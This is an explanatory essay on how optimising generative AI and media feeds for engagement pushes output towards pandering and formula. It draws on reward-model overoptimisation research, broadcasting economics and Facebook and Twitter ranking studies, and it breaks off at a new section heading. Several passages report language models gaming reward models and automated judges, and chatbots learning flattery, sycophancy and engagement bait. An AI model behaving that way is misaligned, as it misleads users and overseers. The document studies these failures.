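# Optimising generative AI for engagement, and why the results tend towards pandering and formula

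## What engagement optimisation is and what "lowest common denominator" means

Engagement optimisation means adjusting a system so that people do more of something measurable with its output, such as clicking on it, watching it to the end, sharing it, replying to it or coming back the next day. Social media companies do this when they decide which posts to put at the top of a feed. With generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, companies can make new items for this purpose as well as choose among existing ones. For example, a company can train a chatbot on whether users keep talking, or have a machine write fifty adverts and run the one that draws the most clicks. Critics often say that the results sink to the "lowest common denominator", a phrase that covers several complaints with different causes.

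### Engagement, and why companies measure it

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It defines engagement as an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. It treats retention as a separate fact about the user, namely whether they choose to use the platform again. In looser usage, engagement also includes returning to the platform, and retention is the share of users who come back after a given number of days.

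Neither quantity measures enjoyment or benefit. Companies rely on them largely because behaviour is easy to record and every visit produces more data. Surveys reach only a small fraction of users, and one platform at the workshop reported that its predictions of survey answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers. Companies also need to retain users, and Cunningham and colleagues find strong evidence that ranking posts by predicted engagement does this better than showing posts in chronological order.

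Which version of a system gets more engagement can depend on how long the test runs. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed without some of its quality filters, chiefly those against clickbait and pages built to carry adverts. After a month these users were more active on most measures, but after two years they were less active. Platforms usually choose between versions with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares what they do. The typical test before a launch lasts only a week or two, so it could easily have favoured the feed with fewer filters.

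Researchers also have no agreed measure of success for entertainment that could replace engagement. Kommers and Holtzman (2026), in *AI as Entertainment*, point out that AI evaluations measure both the benefits and the harms of intelligence, but for culture they look almost only for harms. Minutes watched are an easy substitute when there is no scale for how good a story or joke is.

### Three ways to point a generator at a reward

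A language model writes one word fragment at a time, choosing each according to probabilities. Someone who wants more engaging text can change the instructions the model is given, choose among its drafts, or adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these three methods, which it calls text, selection and weights.

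Prompting changes a model's instructions but not the model itself, so deleting the instructions undoes the change. A person asks for a headline that people will click, looks at the results and edits the request. Software can run the same loop. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used an optimiser in which a second language model reads a batch of outputs with their scores and rewrites the instructions. The optimiser keeps the new instructions if the average score goes up.

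Best-of-N sampling generates N outputs and shows the reader only the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how well people will respond to an output. Developers typically train it on pairs of outputs in which a person has marked the better one. Best-of-N can only show outputs that the generator would sometimes have written anyway, but with a large N it can find ones that are extremely rare.

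Preference training changes a model's weights, and so affects how it behaves in every later conversation. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes it in three stages. Developers first train the model on good sample answers. They then collect pairs of its answers, ask people to choose between them, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. This drift is usually measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and directly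 raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Engagement is hard to train on directly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. An A/B test gave them aggregate figures for a whole version after a week, which a training algorithm could not use to improve a particular reply. So they trained reward models as a proxy for engagement, mainly on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply, and partly on signals such as whether the user wrote back within ten minutes. The signals were also flawed. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are more common, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups could reward flattery.

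### Proxies, Goodhart's law and a small example

All these scores are proxies, which are measurable quantities that developers reward in place of what they actually want. Meta's reward model was a proxy for engagement, which was itself a proxy for whatever good the chatbot did its users.

The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trace the modern formulation to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, and many of its ideas to Donald Campbell in 1969 and Goodhart in 1975. AI researchers call this problem specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means that a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want.

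Definitions vary a little. Biddulph and Carroll count any behaviour that raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Wahi also includes tricks that leave quality unchanged, and reports a case in which a new prompt raised the share of a system's explanations that an automated judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The prompt did this by using vocabulary the judge favoured, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Such tricks can arise without any person or machine intending them, because keeping whatever scores highest is enough to produce them.

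Suppose a writer splits ten units of effort between substance, s, and bait, b. Clicks equal s + 2b, and the value to the reader equals s − b. With all the effort in substance, the piece gets 10 clicks and is worth 10 to the reader. Each unit moved into bait adds one click and removes two units of value. Optimising only for clicks moves all ten units into bait, which raises clicks from 10 to 20 and lowers value from 10 to −10. Clicks had some merit as a measure at first because substance also attracts them, but bait attracts twice as many for the same effort.

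In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) develop a fuller version in which creators compete for a place in a feed. It softens the conclusion in two ways. First, readers refuse anything whose value to them is below zero. Under that rule, the shift from quality to bait in the ten-unit example stops halfway, at five units of each, with 15 clicks and a value of 0. Second, quality and bait tend to rise together, because readers tolerate more bait in a better piece. With twenty units of effort, for example, the same arithmetic gives ten of each. The researchers prove the general result for their model and find the same correlation in a set of Twitter posts, so bait in a piece is weak evidence that substance is missing.

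Even in this model, a feed ranked by engagement can leave users worse off than one that picks at random from the items they would accept. The model also assumes that users can judge an item before they consume it. If they can judge it only after clicking, the value they get from it can fall below zero.

### What happens when optimisation goes too far

Mild optimisation against a flawed proxy often does some good, which makes the later harm easy to miss. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a generator has three possible replies to a question. Two come up 49% of the time each and have a true quality of 0.9 and 0.6. The third comes up 2% of the time and has a true quality of 0.4, but a flaw in the reward model gives it the top score. The reward model ranks the other two correctly.

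When best-of-N is applied to these numbers, a single draw has an average quality of 0.74. The best of four averages 0.84, because the reward model usually picks the better of the two common replies. Among a hundred draws, however, the bad reply appears 87% of the time and is always chosen when it does, so average quality falls to 0.47, even though the reward model's average score for the chosen reply keeps rising as the number of draws increases.

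Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall, which they call overoptimisation, in real language models. Human judgements on the necessary scale would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the public. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised against the smaller models with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. The smaller models' scores kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N the gold score followed the curve

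R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The gain peaks at d = α/2β. A curve chosen on data up to N = 1,000 went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both put off the damage. No human taste entered the experiment, though, and Gao and colleagues say plainly that it leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what they really want.

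Rafailov and colleagues later found the same rise and fall in performance in DPO and two related methods, so removing the separate reward model does not remove the problem. In their runs with looser limits on drift, performance peaked after about a quarter of the training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, across a range from 600 to 300,000. At that rate, squaring the number of comparisons increases the gain by only about 41%. Both studies still used a model as the judge.

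The evidence from live users comes from Meta. On user conversations, the reward model scored replies from the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot above those from the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. In the A/B test, engagement among people who used the chatbot fell by 2.9%, and the measure of how many people used it barely changed. Nie and colleagues attributed the drop to over-optimisation and afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. This was one bad version out of fifteen, and the test measured engagement, not whether users were better or worse off.

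Not every flawed proxy produces a hump. Wahi gives the simplest counterexample, a reward model that scores everything too high by the same amount. It still ranks everything correctly, so it does no harm. A proxy's errors matter when they favour outputs that the optimiser can reach.

### Pandering, formula and two common denominators

Pandering means giving an audience what it will immediately reward, at the expense of truth, quality or what the audience would want on reflection. Sycophancy is the one-to-one version, in which a chatbot agrees with or flatters a user. Formulaic output repeats the same few safe choices, a separate failure that can occur with or without pandering.

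Biddulph and Carroll built a test that produces pandering without uniformity. Simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true, and the reward favoured agreement when the user was trusting and a sound answer when the user was sceptical. The optimised instructions described this strategy in readable English, and the model told different people different things. By contrast, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that concentrate probability on a narrow set of "safe" replies, which are of little use and need not flatter anyone. This narrowing is a form of mode collapse, and it may be partly due to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text.

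"Lowest common denominator" also has two meanings. Usually, it describes content chosen because the largest number of people will accept it, though few like it best. For example, a comedian who plays a stadium drops the jokes that half the crowd wouldn't understand.

The other sense concerns one person. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain it with a bowl of crisps. A party guest eats nearly all of them, and the host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl. But the guest may have hoped the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right, so the host can't tell whether guests want more just from how much they eat.

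Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive side and a forward-looking side, and treat the forward-looking side's wishes as the person's real ones. After each item, there is a probability p that impulse carries the user straight on to the next. Otherwise, the forward-looking side decides whether to stay, and it has a probability q of still wanting more after each item. Sessions get longer when q rises, which is good for the user, and also when p rises, which can be bad. A platform that records only session length cannot tell which has happened, so even though the model assumes the platform wants its users to be happy, it can still serve them badly.

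Personalisation helps with the first kind of common denominator, because a chatbot that adapts to each user doesn't need to find what a million people share. It may make the second kind worse, because the chatbot can learn one person's weak spots more exactly than any broadcaster could.

Flattery and formula can also have causes other than an engagement reward. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that training against a preference reward model, rather than on clicks or session length, raised the share of replies ending in engagement bait by about 18 percentage points, and by 23 points in models that reason before answering. When Nie and colleagues at Meta hid all emojis from the reward model and kept training, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Judging any case therefore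 requires knowing what the developers or platform rewarded, what changed in the output, who measured the change, and what else could explain it.

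## Broadcast television: why competing channels showed the same programmes

Commercial broadcasters optimised for engagement long before anyone could count clicks. Their programmes were free to watch and advertisers paid to reach the audience, so their income depended largely on how many people watched. American viewers had few channels to choose from. In the 1970s, as Crandall observed in *Regulation of Television Broadcasting*, their sets had perhaps three to five working channels and seventy-five or more empty channel positions.

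Economists offered an explanation for why rival channels make similar programmes even when they are all competent and viewers' tastes differ widely. On this account, the sameness need not be the fault of public taste or timid executives.

### Hotelling's two shops

The oldest version of the argument, in Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929), is about two shops on a street. Customers are spread evenly along the street and must pay to carry their goods home. The public would do best with each shop a quarter of the way in from its end of the street. But if one shopkeeper stays there, the other gains by moving close to him, because she keeps the customers behind her and wins some of those in between. Hotelling thought distance could stand for almost any quality, such as the sourness of cider. He saw the same crowding in the platforms of the Republican and Democratic parties, and wrote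 that buyers everywhere met with "an excessive sameness".

To apply this to free television, suppose programmes range from light to serious along such a line, and each viewer watches whichever of two channels is closer to her taste. Each channel gets half the audience whether the two are at the quarter points or both in the middle, but when both are in the middle, the average viewer is twice as far from what she wants. Neither owner would gain by moving back alone, since a channel that returned to its quarter point would keep only three-eighths of the audience.

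Fifty years later, d'Aspremont, Jaskold Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, showed that this principle of minimum differentiation does not follow from Hotelling's own model, because his shopkeepers also set prices. Sweeting (2010) explains in *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning* that in standard two-product versions with price competition, independent sellers move as far apart as they can to avoid undercutting each other. The crowding result holds when there is no price competition, so it fits free broadcasting better than goods sold at a price, such as cider.

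Hotelling himself noted that if distant customers buy less, the second seller will keep some distance from the first, though less than the public interest requires. Television viewers are customers of this kind because they can switch off the set.

### Steiner's town

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner replaced the line with separate types of programme in a model of radio. Brenner (1978), in *Government Regulation of Radio Program Format Changes*, lists eleven assumptions behind the model. The most important are that each listener will accept only one type and otherwise switches off, that stations offering the same type split its audience equally, and that every station owner wants as many listeners as possible.

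Suppose a town has 100 television viewers, of whom 70 watch only comedy, 20 only drama and 10 only documentaries. The first channel shows comedy and gets 70 viewers. The second channel would get 20 viewers by showing drama, but 35 by splitting the comedy audience, so its owner chooses comedy too. The third owner does the same, because a third of the comedy audience is 23.3 viewers, which is still more than 20. The fourth owner chooses drama, because a fourth comedy channel would get only 17.5. The fifth, sixth and seventh choose comedy. The documentary viewers have no channel until at least the eighth, whose owner would get 10 viewers from any of the three types.

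If one owner ran all three channels, a second comedy would only take viewers from the first, so the owner would show one programme of each type and reach all 100 people, compared with 70 for three rivals. In Brenner's own example, 600 listeners want pop hits, 250 want classical music, 175 want news and 115 want religious programmes. Under competition, no station serves the religious listeners until there are nine stations, while a single owner would serve them with the fourth.

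The rivals and the single owner both try to maximise their audience, so that goal alone cannot explain the duplication. Duplication also requires scarce channels and owners who gain by taking viewers from each other. In this town, seventy people get what they like best and thirty get nothing, which is a failure of variety rather than pandering.

### Second choices and the least objectionable programme

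Steiner's assumption that viewers have no second choice is oddly strict. Brenner points out that nobody had shown this to be true of most listeners, and Paul Klein, who had run audience measurement at the NBC network, thought television viewers behaved very differently. In a 1971 article for *TV Guide*, he argued that people watch television for its own sake and, once they sit down to watch, settle for whatever they object to least, which he called the "least objectionable program". *Policy Discourse and Broadcast Practice*, a study of American broadcasting policy, describes networks aiming at viewers' second choices because these are more alike than their first choices.

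*Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets* (Beebe, 1977) uses second choices of this kind to give counterexamples to Steiner's result. Suppose everyone in the town will accept comedy when nothing they prefer is on. An owner with three channels now reaches all 100 people with a single comedy, and a drama would add costs but no viewers. It also takes more rival channels before one of them switches to drama. When n channels all show comedy, each gets 100/n viewers, so a channel gains viewers by switching only if 100/n is below 20, which requires more than five channels.

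| Channels in the town | Rivals, no second choices | Rivals, all accept comedy | One owner, no second choices | One owner, all accept comedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 comedy | 3 comedy | 1 of each type | 1 comedy |
| 4 | 3 comedy, 1 drama | 4 comedy | 1 of each type | 1 comedy |
| 6 | 5 comedy, 1 drama | 5 comedy, 1 drama | 1 of each type | 1 comedy |

The advice about ownership therefore reverses when viewers will accept a second choice. Steiner's assumptions favour a monopoly, but if there is a programme that everyone will tolerate, a monopolist has no reason to make anything else, while competing channels eventually will if there are enough of them. Audience figures also become misleading, because four comedy channels attract all 100 viewers even though 30 of them would rather watch something else.

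Real viewers presumably fall between these extremes. Spitzer's *Television Duopoly in Small Markets and Diversity of the Airwaves* models a town with three stations and 1,000 viewers, of whom 700 want moderate news, 150 liberal and 150 conservative. Three separate owners all choose moderate news. If two stations merge and viewers will watch only a little of their second choice, the merged owner switches one station to a minority view. If viewers will watch a lot of their second choice, the owner instead drops news from one station, and variety falls slightly. Spitzer concludes that regulators should generally allow such mergers. The article grew out of consulting for the broadcasters' trade association, which did not pay for it.

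### What advertisers pay for

So far every viewer has counted equally, however much she cares about the programme, which is roughly how advertisers pay. Brenner imagines 100,000 drivers who would each pay 75 cents a year for background music, and 50,000 listeners who would each pay $2 a year for progressive rock. Rock is worth $100,000 a year in total to its listeners, compared with $75,000 for background music. A station funded by advertising will still play background music if advertisers pay the same for each listener.

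Advertisers value some listeners more than others, depending on what those listeners are likely to buy. If advertisers cared only about the news audience in Brenner's earlier example, every station might broadcast news, and total listening would fall.

Spence and Owen (1977), in *Television Programming, Monopolistic Competition, and Welfare*, built a model that includes how much each viewer would pay. Wildman and Owen later summarised the results in *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry*. They report that competition for advertising is biased against programmes with small audiences, programmes that a few people value very highly, and programmes that cost a lot to make. A costly drama that a small group loves faces all three biases. Because programmes in this model can differ by degrees, rivals offer slightly different versions of the most popular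 kind of programme rather than exact copies.

A real dispute of this kind arose in Chicago in 1972, when a prospective buyer of WEFM, a classical music station that had reported years of losses, announced plans to switch it to rock. Listeners had no way to outbid the advertisers, so they petitioned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, and then went to court. Under the eventual settlement, the buyer took over the station and agreed to pay $60,000 towards the listeners' legal costs and to give its record library to two other stations.

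Subscription lets people who care more pay more. In the town without second choices, if advertisers pay $1 per viewer and each drama fan would pay $3 for a drama channel, the third channel's owner could make $23.30 by showing comedy with adverts, $20 by showing drama with adverts, or $60 by selling drama to its fans. Drama is now her most profitable option even before the comedy audience splits four ways. Charging viewers also brings back price competition, which gives channels a reason to differ.

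Subscriptions can also pay for programmes that would lose money if sold separately. Wildman and Owen give an example with two viewers. The first would pay $10 for programme A and $3 for programme B, and the second would pay $6 for A and $9 for B. Sold separately, A earns at most $12, so nobody would make it if it cost $14. Sold together for $13, the two programmes earn $26, which covers the $14 cost of A and a $6 cost for B.

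Subscription does not remove every bias. Wildman and Owen note that competing pay channels also often crowd into popular types of programme, though much less. Charging also excludes people who would enjoy a programme but won't pay the price, even though letting them watch would cost almost nothing. Wildman and Owen's simulation suggested that the market might produce too many pay channels for this reason, but it left out minority tastes, and serving those tastes is the main argument for pay channels.

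### What happened with more channels and fewer owners

With the invented numbers above, the three to five channels that Crandall described would all show comedy if everyone accepted it. A different split of tastes would move the threshold, so the example doesn't test the argument, only illustrates it. More networks might not have been affordable anyway. *Policy Discourse and Broadcast Practice* cites an estimate, reprinted by the FCC in 1980, that the United States could support six national networks in ideal conditions and no more than four in realistic ones.

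Some critics did expect many more channels to make a difference. When channels were scarce, an essay in The New York Review of Books predicted that if thirty-six of them were selling soap operas, at least one would try ballet. The essay also offered a rival explanation for poor programmes, putting some of the blame on unimaginative network bureaucracies. It argued that programmes were probably worse than a mass audience required, since millions loved *Sesame Street* and commercial television had not imitated it. None of the models above would predict that networks would fail to imitate a popular programme.

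Radio provides better data, because there are many local markets to compare. Berry and Waldfogel (2001), in *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?*, counted stations and formats, such as country or classical, in 243 American markets. In 1993 the markets with fewer than 15 stations averaged 11.3 stations and 7.6 formats. Those with more than 30 averaged 35.9 stations and 16.2 formats. The second group had about three times as many stations but about twice as many formats, which fits the prediction that extra channels add variety along with a good deal of duplication. Bigger cities may also have more varied tastes, so the extra stations may not explain the whole difference in formats.

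Berry and Waldfogel studied ownership using a 1996 law that relaxed the limits on how many local stations one company could own. The law allowed more consolidation in larger markets, so they could compare markets it affected to different degrees. Between 1993 and 1997 the average number of owners fell from 18.6 to 14.9, while the number of formats rose from 11.5 to 14.8. Formats per station rose most where ownership became most concentrated, and this result held in their checks. The effect on the total number of formats was less certain. Their main estimate was that losing one owner added about 0.15 of a format, but the effect disappeared in comparable estimates that allowed for trends before 1993.

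Counting formats is also a crude way to measure variety. Fourteen of the thirty most-played songs on "rock" stations were also in the top thirty on "alternative" stations. Sweeting instead compared the playlists of 1,094 stations between 1998 and 2001. When one company bought two stations of the same type in the same city, it made their playlists less alike, consistent with Steiner's reasoning. But it also moved them closer to competitors' playlists, so overall variety did not rise, and the company gained its extra listeners from other stations. Because the purchases were not random, Sweeting inferred the cause mainly from the timing of the changes. He also found that separately owned stations were less similar than the simplest version of Hotelling's argument implies.

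The evidence on second choices is mixed as well. Berry and Waldfogel cite studies showing that more people listen to radio in markets with more variety, which suggests that some people switch off when their favourite type is missing. Yet the added variety after the 1996 law did not significantly increase listening.

Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel estimated in *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets* that a planner who considered only stations and advertisers would close 50 to 60% of the stations in most formats, which suggests how much duplication there may be. The estimate leaves out listeners' enjoyment, so it cannot show that listeners would be better off with fewer stations.

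Music radio is an imperfect guide to television because a new drama costs far more than a new playlist. In the 1980s, Wildman and Owen reported that cable and video recordings had not yet driven any type of programme off ordinary television, although some major boxing matches had moved to pay channels.

### What the models predict for generated media

Documentaries stay off the air in Steiner's town because there are few channels and each programme has to attract enough viewers to cover its cost. If a programme costs as much as advertisers pay for 15 viewers, nobody will make the documentary for its ten viewers, even with unlimited channels. If generative AI cuts the cost to a tenth of what advertisers pay for one viewer, a programme for a single person makes a profit. Personal feeds can deliver such programmes, so programme-makers should have less reason to seek a common denominator between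 people, though they may still seek one among a single person's conflicting wishes.

Even if everyone will accept comedy, a single owner has a reason to cater to other tastes if she earns more when people watch for longer. In Berry and Waldfogel's theoretical model, people listen for longer when a station is closer to their taste. In one of their examples, two rival stations sit together in the middle of the line of tastes, and a company that buys both can raise its profit per station by more than 80% by moving them to the quarter points. A platform that earns money from every minute of viewing has the same reason to find out who prefers drama.

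The main objection is that items that are cheap to make may come from a model that is expensive to train. If a company trains one model for everybody, it needs a default style, and if the company chooses that style by pooling people's votes, the 70 comedy lovers can outvote the other 30 every time. Users can ask for a drama, which television viewers couldn't do, but this helps only if they think to ask and the model writes drama well. If only a few companies can afford to train good models, the n in 100/n may be the number of models rather than the number of videos or stories they produce.

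Cheap personal programmes could also drive out expensive shared ones. Wildman and Owen describe a broadcast that just covers its costs with two groups watching. One group would prefer something else, and leaves when video cassettes make it available. The broadcast no longer covers its costs and goes off the air, so the remaining viewers have to buy recordings of a programme they used to get free. In their example, these viewers lose more than the first group gains, even though there is now more to choose from.

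## Social media feeds ranked by clicks and reactions

Social media ended the shortage of channels, since anyone can publish a post at almost no cost and each user sees a different selection. Software picks the posts, largely by predicting which ones a user will click on, watch or reply to. In the cases below, people still wrote the posts, so rewards for engagement could change what they wrote as well as what readers saw.

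### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed the ranking of its News Feed, where users spent most of their time on the platform. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted people to interact more with friends and family and to spend less time passively watching videos, which research had linked to lower well-being. According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

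The new target was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji (such as a heart or an angry face) or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook had some evidence for this approach. KEYT, a television station, reported that the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than how.

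This list of points doesn't distinguish a friendly comment from a furious one. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all those comments counted as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes before any multipliers. BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals did poorly, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

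BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, so it had its own reasons to complain, but political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same thing. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and blaming Facebook may have suited them. Still, the parties described pandering that they disliked doing, and many worried about the long-term effects on democracy.

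The change worked as measured by engagement. In tests that August, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, although they spent less time there, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But many users Facebook surveyed that summer thought the quality of their feeds had declined.

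It is harder to say how much of the anger came from the ranking. About fourteen months after the change, Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, reported data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that articles on abortion, religion and guns were doing well and that "angry" reactions dominated many pages. It added that such articles might have risen even without the change. An ordinary A/B test couldn't have settled this, because publishers write the same posts for users in both groups.

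Facebook's data scientists blamed part of the problem on "downstream MSI", which moved a post up the feed if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false ones, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it to other subjects if it reduced MSI much. By September 2020 a reaction emoji was worth between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to whether people would comment on or share political posts.

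### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) isolated the effect of ranking by comparing two feeds from the same moment for each of 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets, mixed together in random order. The chronological set already reflected whom the user had chosen to follow, so any difference between the sets came from the ranking.

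The researchers measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the ratings vary in the chronological feed. The tweets picked for engagement expressed more anger (0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and were more hostile towards political opponents (0.24 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers felt angrier after the engagement tweets (0.27 SD) and worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD), though they also felt slightly happier (0.12 SD).

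Users also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Economists call this a stated preference, as opposed to a revealed preference, which they infer from what people do. The engagement tweets scored slightly higher on stated preference than the chronological feed's tweets overall (0.06 SD), but the political ones scored 0.18 SD lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so the gap between what held people's attention and what they said they wanted was mostly in political tweets.

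Milli and colleagues also tested a third ranking, which kept the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of about twenty. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from the disappearance of tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common. Ranking by what people say they want can therefore also produce a kind of pandering.

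When tweets tied, the researchers chose the less hostile ones instead of choosing at random. This small change greatly reduced hostility without showing users more from their own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. The audit measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time, and those reactions may not last.

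### Why longer use can mean lower welfare

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, each person has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. The model offers one explanation of how a feed can hold people's attention without giving them what they want. As before, p is the probability that impulse makes the user continue to the next item, and q is the probability that the forward-looking side still wants more. Let v be the average value of an item while the forward-looking side is interested, and W the value of whatever else the user could do in the same time.

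A visit has two phases. The forward-looking side wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. After that, further items are worth nothing to it, but impulse keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one wastes W. The average length of a visit, T, and the user's average net gain, S, are therefore:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

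The forward-looking side also decides whether to open the app, and won't if S would be negative. The table uses v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Net gain per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds genuine interest for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Pulls harder on impulse | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Pulls harder still | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Pulls too hard | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

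Switching from the starting content to either kind of five-item content would lengthen visits by the same amount, but one switch more than doubles the user's gain and the other cuts it by three-quarters. If the platform can change only p, visits are longest at p = 0.8, where the user gains nothing. Any further increase makes the user quit abruptly after a long period of rising use.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if impulse never has much pull and all items are about equally valuable, the content that maximises engagement is nearly the best for users. When engagement does conflict with value to users, the most engaging content must either appeal more to impulse than the content that is best for users, or hold interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second problem can arise even if users have no impulsive side, for example when a platform offers a series of long instructional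 videos where one short video would do.

Content that appeals to impulse can also be good for people. Suppose that in the starting case, raising p also makes items more enjoyable, so that v = 3 + 2p. The user's gain then rises from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to 3.2 at p = 0.8. Platforms could look for the turning point by surveying people after their visits. In the model, once visits are long enough, satisfaction rises with length if q > p and falls if p > q.

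Giving people what they want on reflection may not always be good for society. In the Twitter study, ranking posts by users' considered answers removed their political opponents from the feed. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate.

### When the reward raises quality as well as bait

Kleinberg and colleagues assume the range of content is fixed, but BuzzFeed and the Polish party changed what they wrote. Immorlica and colleagues model that response. In their model, readers refuse anything that isn't worth their time, so rewarding engagement can lead creators to invest more in both quality and bait.

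Readers get better work when bait takes less effort to produce. In the ten-unit example from the first section, bait and quality took equal effort, and the writer produced five units of each. If bait takes half as much effort, she can produce about 6.7 units of each, and if it takes none, she can produce ten of each. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds generally when all readers tolerate bait equally, and they suggest that platforms should publish their ranking rules so that authors waste less effort working them out.

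Readers don't benefit from the extra quality because the bait cancels it out, leaving them with zero value in all three cases. If the feed rewarded only quality, the same ten units of effort would produce a piece worth 10 to the reader. If readers would slightly enjoy a piece made with no effort, and all tolerate bait equally, a random feed leaves them better off than one ranked by engagement, because authors competing for engagement add bait until it cancels that enjoyment. If readers differ in their tolerance, either feed can be better for them.

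Ranking by engagement can even reduce total engagement. In the model, this happens when there are many types of reader with very different tolerance for bait. Each author then aims at one small group and has little reason to invest in quality. Ranking by quality makes authors compete for all readers, and the better work can attract more engagement overall. If all readers are alike, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality.

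The two models are compatible, and Immorlica and colleagues use Kleinberg's feed as an example, treating its pull on impulse as the bait. In both models, pursuing engagement can reduce the user's gain to zero but no lower, because people avoid anything they expect to leave them worse off. BuzzFeed's post about white people fits the second model poorly, since many people who objected to it commented instead of ignoring it, and those comments earned points too.

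The data support this only weakly. Immorlica and colleagues used survey responses from 1,730 Twitter users to compare how angry a tweet's author seemed with how many favourites the tweet received. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement feed, and close to zero for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. They treated favourites as a sign of quality, but favourites are also a form of engagement, so the correlation may only show that angry tweets attract more favourites.

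### Experiments that changed people's feeds

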